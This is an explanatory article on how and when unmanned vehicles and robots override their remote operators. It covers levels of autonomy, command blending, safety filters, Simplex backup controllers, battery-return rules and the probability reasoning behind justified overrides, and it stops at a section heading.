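# When an Unmanned Vehicle Overrides Its Operator: Adaptive Autonomy and Human Control

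## What does it mean for an unmanned vehicle to override its operator?

An unmanned vehicle is a car, aircraft, ship or ground robot with nobody on board to drive it. Its operator is the person who commands, guides or supervises it from elsewhere. Most of the time the vehicle does what the operator commands. It overrides the operator when it does something else on its own initiative, usually because its sensors have detected something the operator is unaware of.

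*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) describes a simple case in which a small ground robot in France overrode its operator. Operators had to find a metal target outdoors and read a short message on each side of it. The messages were legible only when the robot's camera was within 1.5 metres, so the operator steered the robot by joystick for the close work. While the operator still had a message to read, the experimenters triggered a low-battery signal, and the robot switched itself out of manual mode and set off for base by the shortest route. On the operator's screen, a battery icon turned orange, the word "Supervised" flashed twice and the mission display changed to "Back to base".

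Returning to base and continuing to the reading are both reasonable choices. If the robot returns without the reading, it has failed its task, but continuing could drain its battery and leave it stranded in the field.

### Driving, supervising and advising from a distance

The meaning of an override depends on what the operator was doing beforehand. In remote driving, a distant human steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle. In remote assistance, a distant human gives an automated vehicle information or advice, and the vehicle does the driving. SAE J3016, the engineering standard for driving automation, defines both terms, but people still use them loosely. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) propose a more precise test, based on where the human's input enters the vehicle's software, which they divide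 into sensing, planning and acting. The human is driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators, and assisting if it enters at the sensing or planning stage.

Under this test, the operator's equipment does not determine whether the operator is driving or assisting. Suppose a car stops because its software cannot classify a dark patch ahead as an obstacle or a shadow. A remote operator makes the motions of driving over the patch with a steering wheel and pedals. The operator is still only assisting, because the software uses this input only to mark the patch as harmless, then plans and drives the path itself.

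Shi and colleagues note that a vehicle can still check a remote assistant's input, replan or override it. A robotaxi that rejects a remote human's advice may therefore be working as designed. With remote driving, an override requires an additional mechanism, such as software on the vehicle that blocks steering towards a collision.

The British standards body BSI (2023) also counts someone who only watches the road as a remote driver, even if they don't touch the controls all day, as long as they are watching in order to step in immediately for safety.

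In supervisory control, an older and broader idea, the human sets goals and watches while a computer does the moment-to-moment steering. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists five roles for the supervisor, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns for next time. The French robot moved between the two arrangements, following waypoints to the search area under supervision before the operator drove it remotely around the target.

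In all these arrangements the operator tends to have less situation awareness, which is knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next, than a driver on board would. A driver on board feels the wheels slip and can turn to look at a noise, while a remote operator has only what the cameras pick up, compressed for the network. The video also arrives late. At 36 kilometres an hour a vehicle covers ten metres a second, so with a half-second delay the operator sees the view from five metres back, and any command takes more time to reach the vehicle.

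Conditions in the field can be much worse. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) describe the robots that searched the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001, where tired operators could see very little because of dust and poor light. At Fukushima in 2011, plant workers in hazmat suits drove robots for hours after brief training. Workload, the mental effort a task demands, is high in such conditions. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, by performance on a second task or by bodily signs such as heart rate. An operator concentrating on a narrow video picture has little attention left for a battery icon.

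The vehicle reads its own battery level and distance sensors directly, without a network in between, and it can carry an instrument that the human lacks. But the operator can also make relevant judgments. Chiou and colleagues mention judging whether a victim is dead or alive, and weighing a risk on incomplete information. The French robot could measure its battery charge but had no way to measure how much the label was worth.

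### Who may change the level of automation?

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and manipulators, introduced the best-known scale for describing how a human and a machine divide a task. It has ten levels. In the later version that Chen and colleagues print, the human does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the human, up to level 10, where it ignores the human altogether.

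Sheridan explained in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the levels were a reply to the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, and he replied that the original report was never meant to provide any. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) has a deeper objection, which is that a single scale ties more automation to less human control. He treats them as two separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a high degree of both.

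The scale also leaves out who may switch a robot from one level to another during an override, and whose command prevails if the operator pushes the joystick the opposite way. It describes the states before and after the switch well enough. While the operator held the joystick, the French robot was at or near level 1. A moment later it was driving home and informing the operator with an icon, which is roughly level 7.

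Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, sort systems by who may change how much the machine decides. In adjustable autonomy, the operator makes the change. In adaptive autonomy, the machine makes it, according to the situation or the operator's state. In mixed initiative, either may change who is in control.

In their simulation, a supervisor oversaw 200 robots searching for missing people. The robots could either sweep wide areas or comb the ground around a clue.

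| Arrangement | Who may change the level | How the simulated searchers switched to a close search |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable autonomy | The operator | The supervisor marked out a small area and assigned searchers to it |
| Adaptive autonomy | The machine | Searchers switched by themselves once the supervisor had confirmed that an object belonged to a missing person |
| Mixed initiative | Either | Both routes were open |

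*Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, by Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, describes the operator's role as "meta-level control", in which the human chooses the level of autonomy and the robot has some latitude within it. An adaptive machine chooses the level itself, so it needs a rule for doing so. Hardin and Goodrich list the usual triggers for a change, including a shift in the operator's workload, bodily signs of stress, and the robot's diagnosis that it is making no progress.

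A deadline can serve as a trigger as well. In 2009 Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, gave a simulated robot three goals: obey the human's commands, find a spot with good radio transmission, and send the team's data before time ran out. Only the robot could measure the signal. Its software ranked each goal by a priority,

priority = importance × urgency,

where importance is the expected benefit minus the costs. For a goal with a deadline, urgency rises in a straight line from a minimum to a maximum as the time runs down. The experimenters held importance constant and gave obedience a fixed urgency. So early in the run the robot followed commands, and at some point the rising line for transmitting the data crossed the flat line for obeying. From then on the robot could act without waiting for an order, or against one. Schermerhorn and Scheutz would resist saying that the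 robot's autonomy increased at that point. In their view it was autonomous throughout, and what changed was how far it went along with commands.

None of these labels specifies who prevails when the operator and the vehicle disagree. Mixed initiative lets both parties change who is in control, but it doesn't specify what happens when they make opposing changes. Chiou and colleagues observed this problem with a physical robot and called it "conflict for control". In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos (2022) added a ranking of how critical each reason for switching is, which reduced such conflicts in a simulated disaster.

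The French robot was a mixed-initiative system. Operators were told in the briefing to let the robot go home when the battery ran low, but they could still take back control by moving the joystick, and they kept it until they released the joystick.

In shared control, the operator and the machine act on the same movement at the same time, so neither hands control to the other. For instance, software may blend its own steering with the operator's. An override can then be quite small, such as a few degrees of steering that the operator did not ask for and may not notice.

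### From suggesting to taking over

"Override" covers a lot of ground, and a vehicle can show initiative without going that far. It helps to separate six steps, in rough order of how much the vehicle takes into its own hands:

- Suggest: a guide robot for a blind person proposes another route, because the present one leads to a crossing that the person cannot safely use.
- Ask: a robot with a blocked path asks the operator whether to go left or right.
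- Delay: an uncrewed boat holds back an ordered turn until another vessel has passed.
- Modify: a remotely driven car follows the operator's steering but caps its speed because there are objects close by.
- Refuse: the same car ignores a steering command that would end in a collision.
- Take over: the French robot leaves the target and drives home.

A vehicle that only suggests or asks leaves the decision with the operator. Delay is the mildest form of override, because the vehicle is then doing something other than what the operator commanded, if only for a few seconds. The boundary is slightly blurred, since a robot that stops to ask is already delaying.

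*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) uses guide dogs to show how refusing differs from taking over. A dog that will not step into the road when a car is coming has refused a command, and the handler stays put. A dog that pulls its handler around an obstacle has briefly taken control of the pair's path. The order of the steps is a poor guide to how dangerous they are, because a vehicle that refuses a command to brake can do far more harm than one that takes over and parks.

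A vehicle does not override its operator by choosing the details of an order. If the operator gives a destination and the vehicle picks the path, it is making a choice the operator left to it.

### What looks like an override and isn't

From the operator's chair, several other events look much the same: the vehicle does something unexpected.

A lost-link routine runs when the connection to the operator fails. The safety concept that Shi and colleagues describe includes a safe stop for such failures. This stop is a kind of minimal risk condition, the safe state a vehicle seeks when it cannot continue, such as standing at the roadside. According to the industry consortium AVSC (2023), automated vehicles also seek this state when they meet circumstances they were not designed to handle. Stopping after a lost link does not override the operator, because no command is arriving. But if a car stops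 because the road ahead is beyond its abilities while a remote operator is ordering it to carry on, the stop is an override.

A malfunction is not an override. A jammed steering actuator can make a vehicle depart from its orders, but no process in the vehicle selected the departure. Nor is a misunderstanding. Mirsky points out that a machine with no autonomy can look rebellious to an onlooker when it has misread an instruction. A healthy vehicle with a bad sensor is a harder case. If the battery gauge is wrong and the robot drives home with a full charge, it has still overridden its operator, though mistakenly, because the override worked as built but relied on a false reading. Faults can also shift control to the operator. When the French robot lost its GPS signal, it fell back to manual mode, which gave the human more to do.

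An operator can also give an order in advance. Suppose a drone pilot sets the aircraft before take-off to turn back at 30 per cent charge, and an hour later it does. The drone is carrying out the pilot's own order, even if the pilot has forgotten the setting. In the French experiment, by contrast, the system's designers set the return rule, and the operator was in the middle of commanding something else. But if the drone pilot now pushes the stick forward and the drone keeps flying home, it is overriding the pilot, even though the pilot set the rule, because it is not following the new command.

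### The reversed veto

Discussions of human control usually give the human the veto. With a human in the loop, the machine proposes an action and waits for a human decision before taking it, as at level 5 of the ladder. With a human on the loop, the machine carries out its proposed action unless a human stops it, as at level 6. Shi and colleagues report the term "remote intervention" for some of the ways an operator overrides an automated car without driving it, such as ordering a safe stop or switching the automation off.

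When a vehicle overrides its operator, the human and the machine swap positions. The human gives a command, and it goes through unless the machine stops it. One could say the machine is on the loop. Mirsky likewise calls a takeover by the machine "the exact opposite" of the familiar handover in which an automated car passes control to its driver.

An override need not take all control from the operator. In France, the robot cancelled the operator's command by driving off, but the operator could cancel that by moving the joystick. If the joystick had stopped working when the battery ran low, the operator could only have watched.

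## How does a vehicle change or refuse a command?

When its battery ran low, the French robot dropped the operator's command and drove home. Most software that alters commands interferes less. It may average the operator's command with one of its own, trim the command until it is safe, or replace it for a few seconds with an emergency manoeuvre. Rules and planners like the French robot's change the vehicle's destination.

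### Averaging the two commands

In blending, the vehicle's software calculates its own command many times a second and averages it with the operator's:

u = (1 − α) · u_operator + α · u_vehicle

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, and α ranges from 0, where the operator drives alone, to 1, where the vehicle drives itself. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, use this one formula to describe many kinds of assistance. They argue that α should depend on how confident the robot is in its prediction of what the operator wants.

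So the robot has to predict the operator's goal first. An earlier paper, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), compares the route so far, plus the shortest way on to each goal, with the shortest route from the start. Suppose a robot starts 8 m from door A and 12 m from door B, and after the operator has driven it 4 m, A is 7 m away and B is 8.5 m away. Going to A would make the whole trip 11 m, a detour of 3 m, while going to B would make it 12.5 m, a detour of only 0.5 m. Under the paper's formula, a goal becomes exponentially less likely as the detour grows. If the likelihood falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each metre of detour, B is about twelve times as likely as A, although a guess from the present position alone would favour A.

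The robot then plans a path to door B, and this path supplies u_vehicle. One simple confidence measure in the 2012 paper is c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a cut-off. With D = 10 m, confidence is 0.15 when the door is 8.5 m away and 0.8 when it is 2 m away, so the robot helps more as it gets closer. A timid design keeps α small even when c is high, while an aggressive one allows a large α when c is still low. Control shifts between the operator and the robot without a definite moment of handover. If the operator turns away from door B, the prediction weakens and α falls with it.

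Many systems skip the prediction. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes a ground robot that mixes the operator's joypad command with the output of an obstacle-avoidance program, with α fixed at 0.5, which its designers chose by rule of thumb. Roboticists still use the formula. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) applies it to a legged robot, and *BlenDAgger* (2026) applies it to robots that learn from human corrections.

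Averaging two safe commands can produce a dangerous one. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead. The operator steers 20° left to avoid it, and the vehicle's planner steers 20° right. With α = 0.5, the combined steering angle is 0.5 × (−20°) + 0.5 × 20° = 0°, and the vehicle drives into the obstacle.

Changing α doesn't help much. If the obstacle is 10 m ahead and 4 m wide, the vehicle has to steer more than 11° to one side to miss it, even ignoring its own width. The blended angle is −20° + 40° × α, so any α between about 0.22 and 0.78 causes a collision. Better goal prediction doesn't help either, because both routes around the obstacle lead to the same door.

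Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, describes the difficulty of choosing weights when averaging the operator's and vehicle's inputs. If the two weights are close, the average is unsafe. If the vehicle's weight is much larger, the vehicle overrides a safe choice by the operator, and if the operator's is much larger, the operator gets no help. He traces the problem to the assumption that the operator and the vehicle each have only one candidate path.

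Trautman's alternative keeps several possible paths for both the operator and the vehicle and picks the most probable combination. The probability includes an agreement factor that shrinks as the vehicle's path departs from the operator's. Suppose the planner rates the right-hand path at 0.6 and the left-hand path at 0.4, and the operator steers left. The left-hand path matches the operator's, so its score stays at 0.4. The right-hand path is 40° away from the operator's, and with a tolerance of 20° its agreement factor is exp(−40²/(2 × 20²)), or about 0.14. This lowers its score to about 0.08, so the vehicle goes left.

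Trautman proved that averaging is suboptimal whenever the operator or the vehicle has more than one plausible path, but he ran no experiments in that paper. The proof also assumes the probabilities are known. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016), he acknowledges that nobody knows the full joint distribution in advance, so a real vehicle has to use an approximation.

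A more modest remedy is to keep the average and check the result. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety filter after the blend on a robot arm. In simulation and in a virtual-reality study with ten people, the arm spent less time too close to obstacles and did its task as well as before. The framework also lowers α when the operator and the robot disagree. Lowering α would let the operator in the example above pass on the left, but it would also give way to an operator steering straight at something, so the filter is still needed.

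Blending by itself has no separate check on the sensors. If the planner calls for a 20° swerve around an obstacle that isn't there, at α = 0.3 the vehicle drifts 6° off the operator's course. An attentive operator can steer against this. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that when the two inputs cancel out, the operator can always find a command that gets the robot moving again, except in some contrived cases. A confident error is worse because the high α gives the planner more weight. *SAPS* (2026), which blends an operator's steering with a large neural network's, lists confident errors among its limitations, along with collisions when the operator and the network steer opposite ways around an obstacle.

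Delayed commands can also cause trouble. In one of Trautman's thought experiments, the operator sees that a gap is closing and steers to the right, but the command arrives a second late, when the vehicle still cannot detect the moving obstacles. Because the command is old, the software gives it little weight, and the blended command steers the vehicle toward the closing gap.

### Trimming the command

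A safety filter passes the operator's command through unless it would break a safety limit, and then changes it as little as possible. The filter doesn't need to predict what the operator wants, but its definition of "safe" must include whether the vehicle can still avoid a future accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no command can stop from crashing.

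For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the stopping distance supplies the definition. The vehicle measures its distance d from the obstacle and its speed v. Its designers know its braking deceleration a and the delay τ before the brakes bite. The safety margin is

h = d − vτ − v²/(2a).

The middle term is the distance the vehicle covers during the delay, and the last is the distance it covers while braking. As long as h is zero or more, the vehicle can still stop in time.

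Take a vehicle moving at 5 m/s, with a = 2.5 m/s² and τ = 0.2 s. It covers 1 m during the delay and 5 m while braking, so it needs 6 m to stop. At 8 m from the obstacle h is 2, and the filter leaves the operator's command alone. At 6 m h reaches zero, and the filter brakes even if the operator is still pushing the joystick forward. Setting h to zero and solving for v gives the highest permitted speed at any distance:

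v_max = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2ad)

| Distance to the obstacle | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 8 m | 5.8 m/s |
| 6 m | 5.0 m/s |
| 3 m | 3.4 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.8 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s |

If the operator keeps pushing forward, the vehicle slows down and stops just short of the obstacle. Once the operator turns away or backs off, the command is safe again and the filter passes it unchanged, so the operator regains control without a handover.

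Braking only when h reaches zero makes for a late, hard stop. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey a smoother method, which limits how quickly the margin may shrink. In its simplest form the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the designer picks. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. A control barrier function is a function h for which some command always satisfies this kind of condition. Among the commands that do, the filter picks the one closest to the operator's, by minimising ‖u − u_operator‖².

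In the example, a vehicle holding 5 m/s loses 5 m of margin per second. With γ = 1 per second, the filter allows this only while h is at least 5 m, so it starts to brake 11 m from the obstacle instead of 6 m. At 8 m from the obstacle, the vehicle has slowed to about 4.7 m/s and is braking at just under 1 m/s², less than half the brakes' maximum. A larger γ makes the filter intervene later and harder. So γ, which the operator may never see, partly determines whether the intervention feels gentle or abrupt.

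"Closest" also needs a definition when a command has several parts. A filter could avoid the same obstacle by braking or by steering a few degrees, so the designer has to decide how many degrees of steering count as much as a change in speed of one metre per second.

The same mathematics works for other limits. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) describes a drone that its pilot can fly freely at 100 km/h or more within a virtual box, but cannot fly out of it. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) uses the margin h = D − 1.8v for a car following another, where D is the gap in metres and v is the following car's speed in metres per second. This margin comes from the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading in kilometres per hour. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application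 to Automated Vehicles* (2022) calculates a truck's safe gap from both its own speed and the speed of the vehicle in front.

The 1.8-second rule doesn't account for how hard the car can brake. In the 2016 simulations, the car kept its gap but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration, because that version didn't cap the wheel force. A real car might not have brakes that strong. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the resulting failure, in which no command satisfies both the safety limit and the limits of the motors or brakes. For vehicles with simple (linear) dynamics, it gives tests that show in advance where a filter will always find a command that satisfies both.

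Some recent filters include a learned component. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter and a learned approximation of it that runs faster. The formal guarantee covers only the exact filter, so the approximation could in principle pass a command that the exact filter would have stopped.

All of these guarantees depend on correct measurements. If the range sensor in the example reads a metre too long, the filter starts braking at 5 m instead of 6 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 2.2 m/s. Wet ground can be worse. If it halves the braking to 1.25 m/s², the vehicle needs 11 m to stop, but the filter still starts braking at 6 m and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 3.5 m/s. Ames and colleagues point out that their condition also steers the vehicle back towards the safe region if noise or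 modelling errors push it out. This helps if a drone strays over a boundary line, but not if a vehicle has already hit a wall.

The opposite error strands the vehicle. If the sensor reports tall grass as a solid object, the filter will stop the vehicle in front of it, even if the operator can clearly see on camera that it is grass.

Designers can subtract an extra safety distance from h to allow for errors, but then the vehicle may refuse to go through gaps that are wide enough for it. *From Perception to Assistance* (2026) shows how such distances add up. An operator deliberately steered a robot arm into traffic cones, with commands that reached 6 cm inside a cone. The collision-avoiding planner kept the arm's hand at least 18 cm away, which was farther than the distance at which avoidance was supposed to begin. This was partly because the software's map made the cones slightly too big and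 partly because the planner reacted before the arm reached that distance.

### Switching to a backup controller

A simple controller is much easier to prove safe than a complicated one, let alone a human. The Simplex architecture therefore lets a primary controller run the vehicle but switches to a simple backup controller when a monitor predicts a safety violation. Hobbs and colleagues use the broader term run-time assurance for systems that check and correct commands during operation, including safety filters. They note that the primary controller can be a human operator, as in the automatic ground collision avoidance systems of fighter jets.

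*Certified Control* (2021) describes a related arrangement in the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the monitor checks whether the vehicle would stay safe if the primary controller ran for one more control interval and the backup controller then took over. If so, the primary controller keeps control. Suppose the vehicle from the stopping example runs this check every tenth of a second. At 5 m/s it travels half a metre per interval and needs 6 m to stop. At 7 m from the obstacle, one more interval would leave 6.5 m, so the operator's command goes through. At 6.4 m, it would leave 5.9 m, so the monitor switches to the backup controller, which brakes.

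When a drone flies straight at a boundary, a Simplex monitor behaves almost the same as a safety filter. They differ more when only part of a command is dangerous. Suppose a pilot commands a drone to fly at 3 m/s along a boundary and 2 m/s towards it. At the boundary, a filter cancels the 2 m/s and lets the drone continue along the boundary at 3 m/s. A Simplex monitor replaces the whole command, and the drone might stop and hover.

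The backup controller's action depends on the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues observe that ground vehicles and hovering aircraft can stop somewhere safe, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying and can circle instead. The designers can work out the safe region beforehand or have the vehicle simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation. Simulation works better for complicated vehicles and changing surroundings, but it becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it predicts.

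The system also needs a rule for when to return control to the operator. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the danger condition clears. If the operator is still pushing forward, control may switch rapidly between the operator and the backup, which Hobbs and colleagues call chatter. A latched system keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a set time, a particular position, or a human's decision to resume. Latching also helps in remote operation, because if video arrives half a second late, a 0.3-second intervention would end before the operator saw it begin.

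A gradual switch avoids the jolt. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one in September 2024 on a modified F-16 with a pilot on board. Their software continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the smallest margin h that the aircraft would have on the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the turn, giving the turn a weight of

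λ = e^(−βh),

where β sets how early the blending begins, and λ stays at 1 if h falls below zero. With β = 1, the turn gets 14 per cent of the weight at h = 2, 61 per cent at h = 0.5 and all of it at h = 0.

This method takes the same average as blending, but the weight depends on the danger instead of on a guess about what the human wants. The guarantee holds because, at the edge of the safe region, the human's share is zero and the aircraft follows a manoeuvre that the software has just checked. The method avoids the left-right collision for the same reason, provided the backup manoeuvre is safe.

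The F-16 completed all fourteen tests, including ones in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. When given an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, the aircraft stayed between them. In a test of g-forces, the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to the corrected command. Its behavior therefore differed slightly from the model on which its guarantee is based. In earlier work that Singletary and colleagues describe, a quadrotor with the same kind of filter stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual fence.

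A Simplex system protects only against a bad primary controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the guarantee is lost if a fault in the operating system crashes the monitor or the backup controller. Shared sensors are a similar weakness, because if the monitor and the primary controller both rely on a camera system that misses a dark cable, neither will react to it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) considers such common faults in learned components and applies the Simplex design to perception, where a simpler safety component works alongside the learned one.

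The monitor can check its own inputs to some extent. Hobbs and colleagues mention watching for a missing "heartbeat" signal from a component and rejecting readings outside a reasonable range. Designers still have to decide what happens after a failed check. Switching the monitor off prevents a false intervention, but it leaves a remote operator unprotected just when the vehicle's sensors are failing. Stopping is usually the better choice for a slow ground vehicle, but an unnecessary manoeuvre by an aircraft on final approach may be more dangerous than not intervening.

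The backup controller doesn't have to be simple if something else checks it. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the backup controller during operation instead of proving it safe in advance. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16s and sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

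### Changing the goal

A blend, a filter or a backup controller changes how the vehicle moves in the next few seconds, but the battery rule in the French experiment changed the robot's goal. Under a rule like this, the vehicle abandons its task and goes home, lands or stops when a measurement crosses a threshold. The operator's command isn't part of the rule, so the vehicle does this whether the operator is one minute from finishing or has barely started.

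A fixed battery threshold for returning to base is crude because it ignores the distance home. Suppose a ground robot uses 2 per cent of its charge for every 100 m and should arrive with 10 per cent to spare. It must leave with 26 per cent from 800 m away, but with only 12 per cent from 100 m away. If it always leaves at 30 per cent, it will abandon a task 100 m from base with enough charge for another 900 m of driving, on top of the trip home and the reserve. From 1,200 m away, it will arrive with only 6 per cent.

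A better rule has the same form as the stopping distance:

h = charge left − charge needed to get home − reserve.

The robot can continue while h is positive, but it must leave when h reaches zero. Hobbs and colleagues treat fuel similarly in an example where a spacecraft must keep its distance from another spacecraft and not run out of fuel.

The rule usually has to latch, meaning that it stays in force once triggered. Otherwise, a robot whose gauge reading fluctuated around the threshold would keep turning round. The operator then needs a way to cancel the return, as with the French robot's joystick, or has to wait until the robot has recharged. A gauge that reads too low will end tasks early, and one that reads too high may leave the robot stranded. A reasonableness check can catch some of these errors. For example, if the reported charge drops from 60 to 20 per cent in one second, a gauge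 error is more likely than a real loss of charge.

When the operator sends a destination or draws a path, a planner that checks routes compares it with the map, obstacles the sensors have detected and the predicted movements of other road users. The planner can then accept, reject or postpone the route.

Suppose a remote assistant tells a car to pass a parked van by using the oncoming lane. The manoeuvre takes 8 seconds and the planner requires a further 3 seconds of clearance, so the lane must be clear for 11 seconds. An oncoming car 150 m away, travelling at 15 m/s, will arrive in 10 seconds, so the first car waits. Once the oncoming car has passed, the same check succeeds and the first car pulls out without another command. If the van left too little room to pass, the planner would reject the command outright.

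Postponing an order is risky because the order can be out of date by the time the car carries it out. If the car waits forty seconds before it pulls out, the assistant may be helping another vehicle and may not expect the car to move. Having the order expire after a few seconds, or requiring the assistant to confirm it again, would avoid this but add more delay.

To choose between rejecting and postponing a command, the planner has to predict whether the obstruction will clear, and the operator may be better at this. Trautman's 2016 paper gives the example of a robot in a hallway where people are waiting for a lift. The operator hears an announcement that the lift is coming and tells the robot to go straight ahead, because the crowd is about to leave. The robot's sensors measure the crowd correctly, but its software does not take the announcement into account. Because the robot has a safeguard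 that ignores unsafe commands, it disregards the operator and moves to the edge of the hallway, where it gets caught in the crowd as people head for the lift.

A planner's map can also be out of date. The planner may reject a road that reopened this morning, or accept one with a new chain across it. Accepting a route means only that the planner found no conflict in its data, so the route may still be unsafe. Designers can keep a filter or a backup controller running underneath the planner to handle hazards the vehicle meets on the way.

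Operators can also give orders in ordinary language through a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAPS*, which deals with robots that handle objects, uses one to generate the robot's part of the blended command and lets the operator correct it by steering. Filters and backup controllers can supervise such models too. Hobbs and colleagues stress that run-time assurance doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so that controller can be a neural network instead of a human with a joystick.

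But a filter for speeds and distances cannot detect a misunderstood order. If the operator says "stop at the second gate" and the vehicle heads for the third, every movement on the way may be safe. A planner could guard against this by showing the chosen gate on a map and asking for confirmation before the vehicle sets off. Refusals also need an explanation, because the operator cannot tell from the video whether a vehicle that stays still after a spoken order misheard it, is waiting for something to pass, or has rejected the route.

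## When is the vehicle right to overrule the operator?

A vehicle that refuses an order may have detected a real danger or may be reacting to a false alarm, and it usually has to act before anyone can tell which. Whether it should override the operator depends on how likely the danger is and how bad it would be to obey a dangerous order or refuse a safe one.

### How much an alarm proves

Suppose a ground robot has a hazard in front of it 2 per cent of the time. Its detector catches 95 per cent of hazards but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe cases. In 10,000 situations there are 200 hazards, of which the detector catches 190. The other 9,800 situations are safe, and the detector raises an alarm in 490 of them. So only 190 of the 680 alarms, or 28 per cent, are real.

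Let C be the harm from a crash and F the harm from a needless override. After an alarm, obeying the operator causes an average harm of 0.28 × C, and overriding causes an average harm of 0.72 × F. Overriding is therefore better if a crash is more than 2.6 times as harmful as a needless override. Most crashes easily meet that condition if the override is only a short stop. This assumes that the override always prevents the crash. If it works half the time, the required ratio doubles to about 5.

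Real hazards often occur in far fewer than 2 per cent of situations. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because collisions are rare, most alarms in a car will be false even if the detector is very good. If the robot met a hazard once in 10,000 situations, the same detector would raise more than 500 false alarms for each real one, and a crash would have to be over 500 times as bad as a needless override to justify overriding the operator. To get back to 2.6 false alarms for each real one, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 20 safe cases to about one in 4,000.

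### The command is evidence too

This calculation leaves out the fact that the operator has just ordered the robot forward. If the operator can see the scene, the order is some evidence that the way is clear. Suppose such an operator would give the order in 90 per cent of safe cases and, through inattention or misjudgement, in 20 per cent of hazardous ones.

| Out of 10,000 situations | Hazard | No hazard |
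|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 9,800 |
| The detector raises an alarm | 190 | 490 |
| It raises an alarm and the operator still orders the robot forward | 38 | 441 |

The chance of a real hazard is now 38 in 479, or 8 per cent, so the vehicle is right to overrule the operator only if a crash is at least 11.6 times as bad as a needless override.

If the hazard is a cable outside the camera's view, the operator is equally likely to order the robot forward whether or not the cable is there. The order then carries no information about the cable, and the ratio returns to 2.6. So the same alarm can justify overriding an operator who cannot see the hazard, but not one with a clear view of it. The vehicle's software can partly check whether the operator could see the hazard, since it has data on where the camera points and how late the video arrives, but it has no data on whether the operator was paying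 attention.

A larger share of warnings is also false when the operator is skilled, because skilled operators prevent many of the events a warning system is meant to catch. In *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, Meyer and Bitan (2002) explain this effect and demonstrate it in an experiment on controlling an industrial process.

The figures of 8 per cent and 11.6 assume that the detector's alarm is independent of the operator's order among hazardous cases, and separately among safe ones. This assumption often fails. Tall grass that triggers a false alarm may also make the operator hesitate. If the operator orders the robot forward in only 60 per cent of the false-alarm cases, the required ratio drops from 11.6 to 7.7. But the hazards that the detector catches may be large, obvious ones that the operator also rarely misses. If the operator orders the robot into only 10 per cent of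 those, the ratio rises to 23. Designers therefore need data on how operators and detectors err together, as well as separate error rates for each.

### Warning the operator or acting directly

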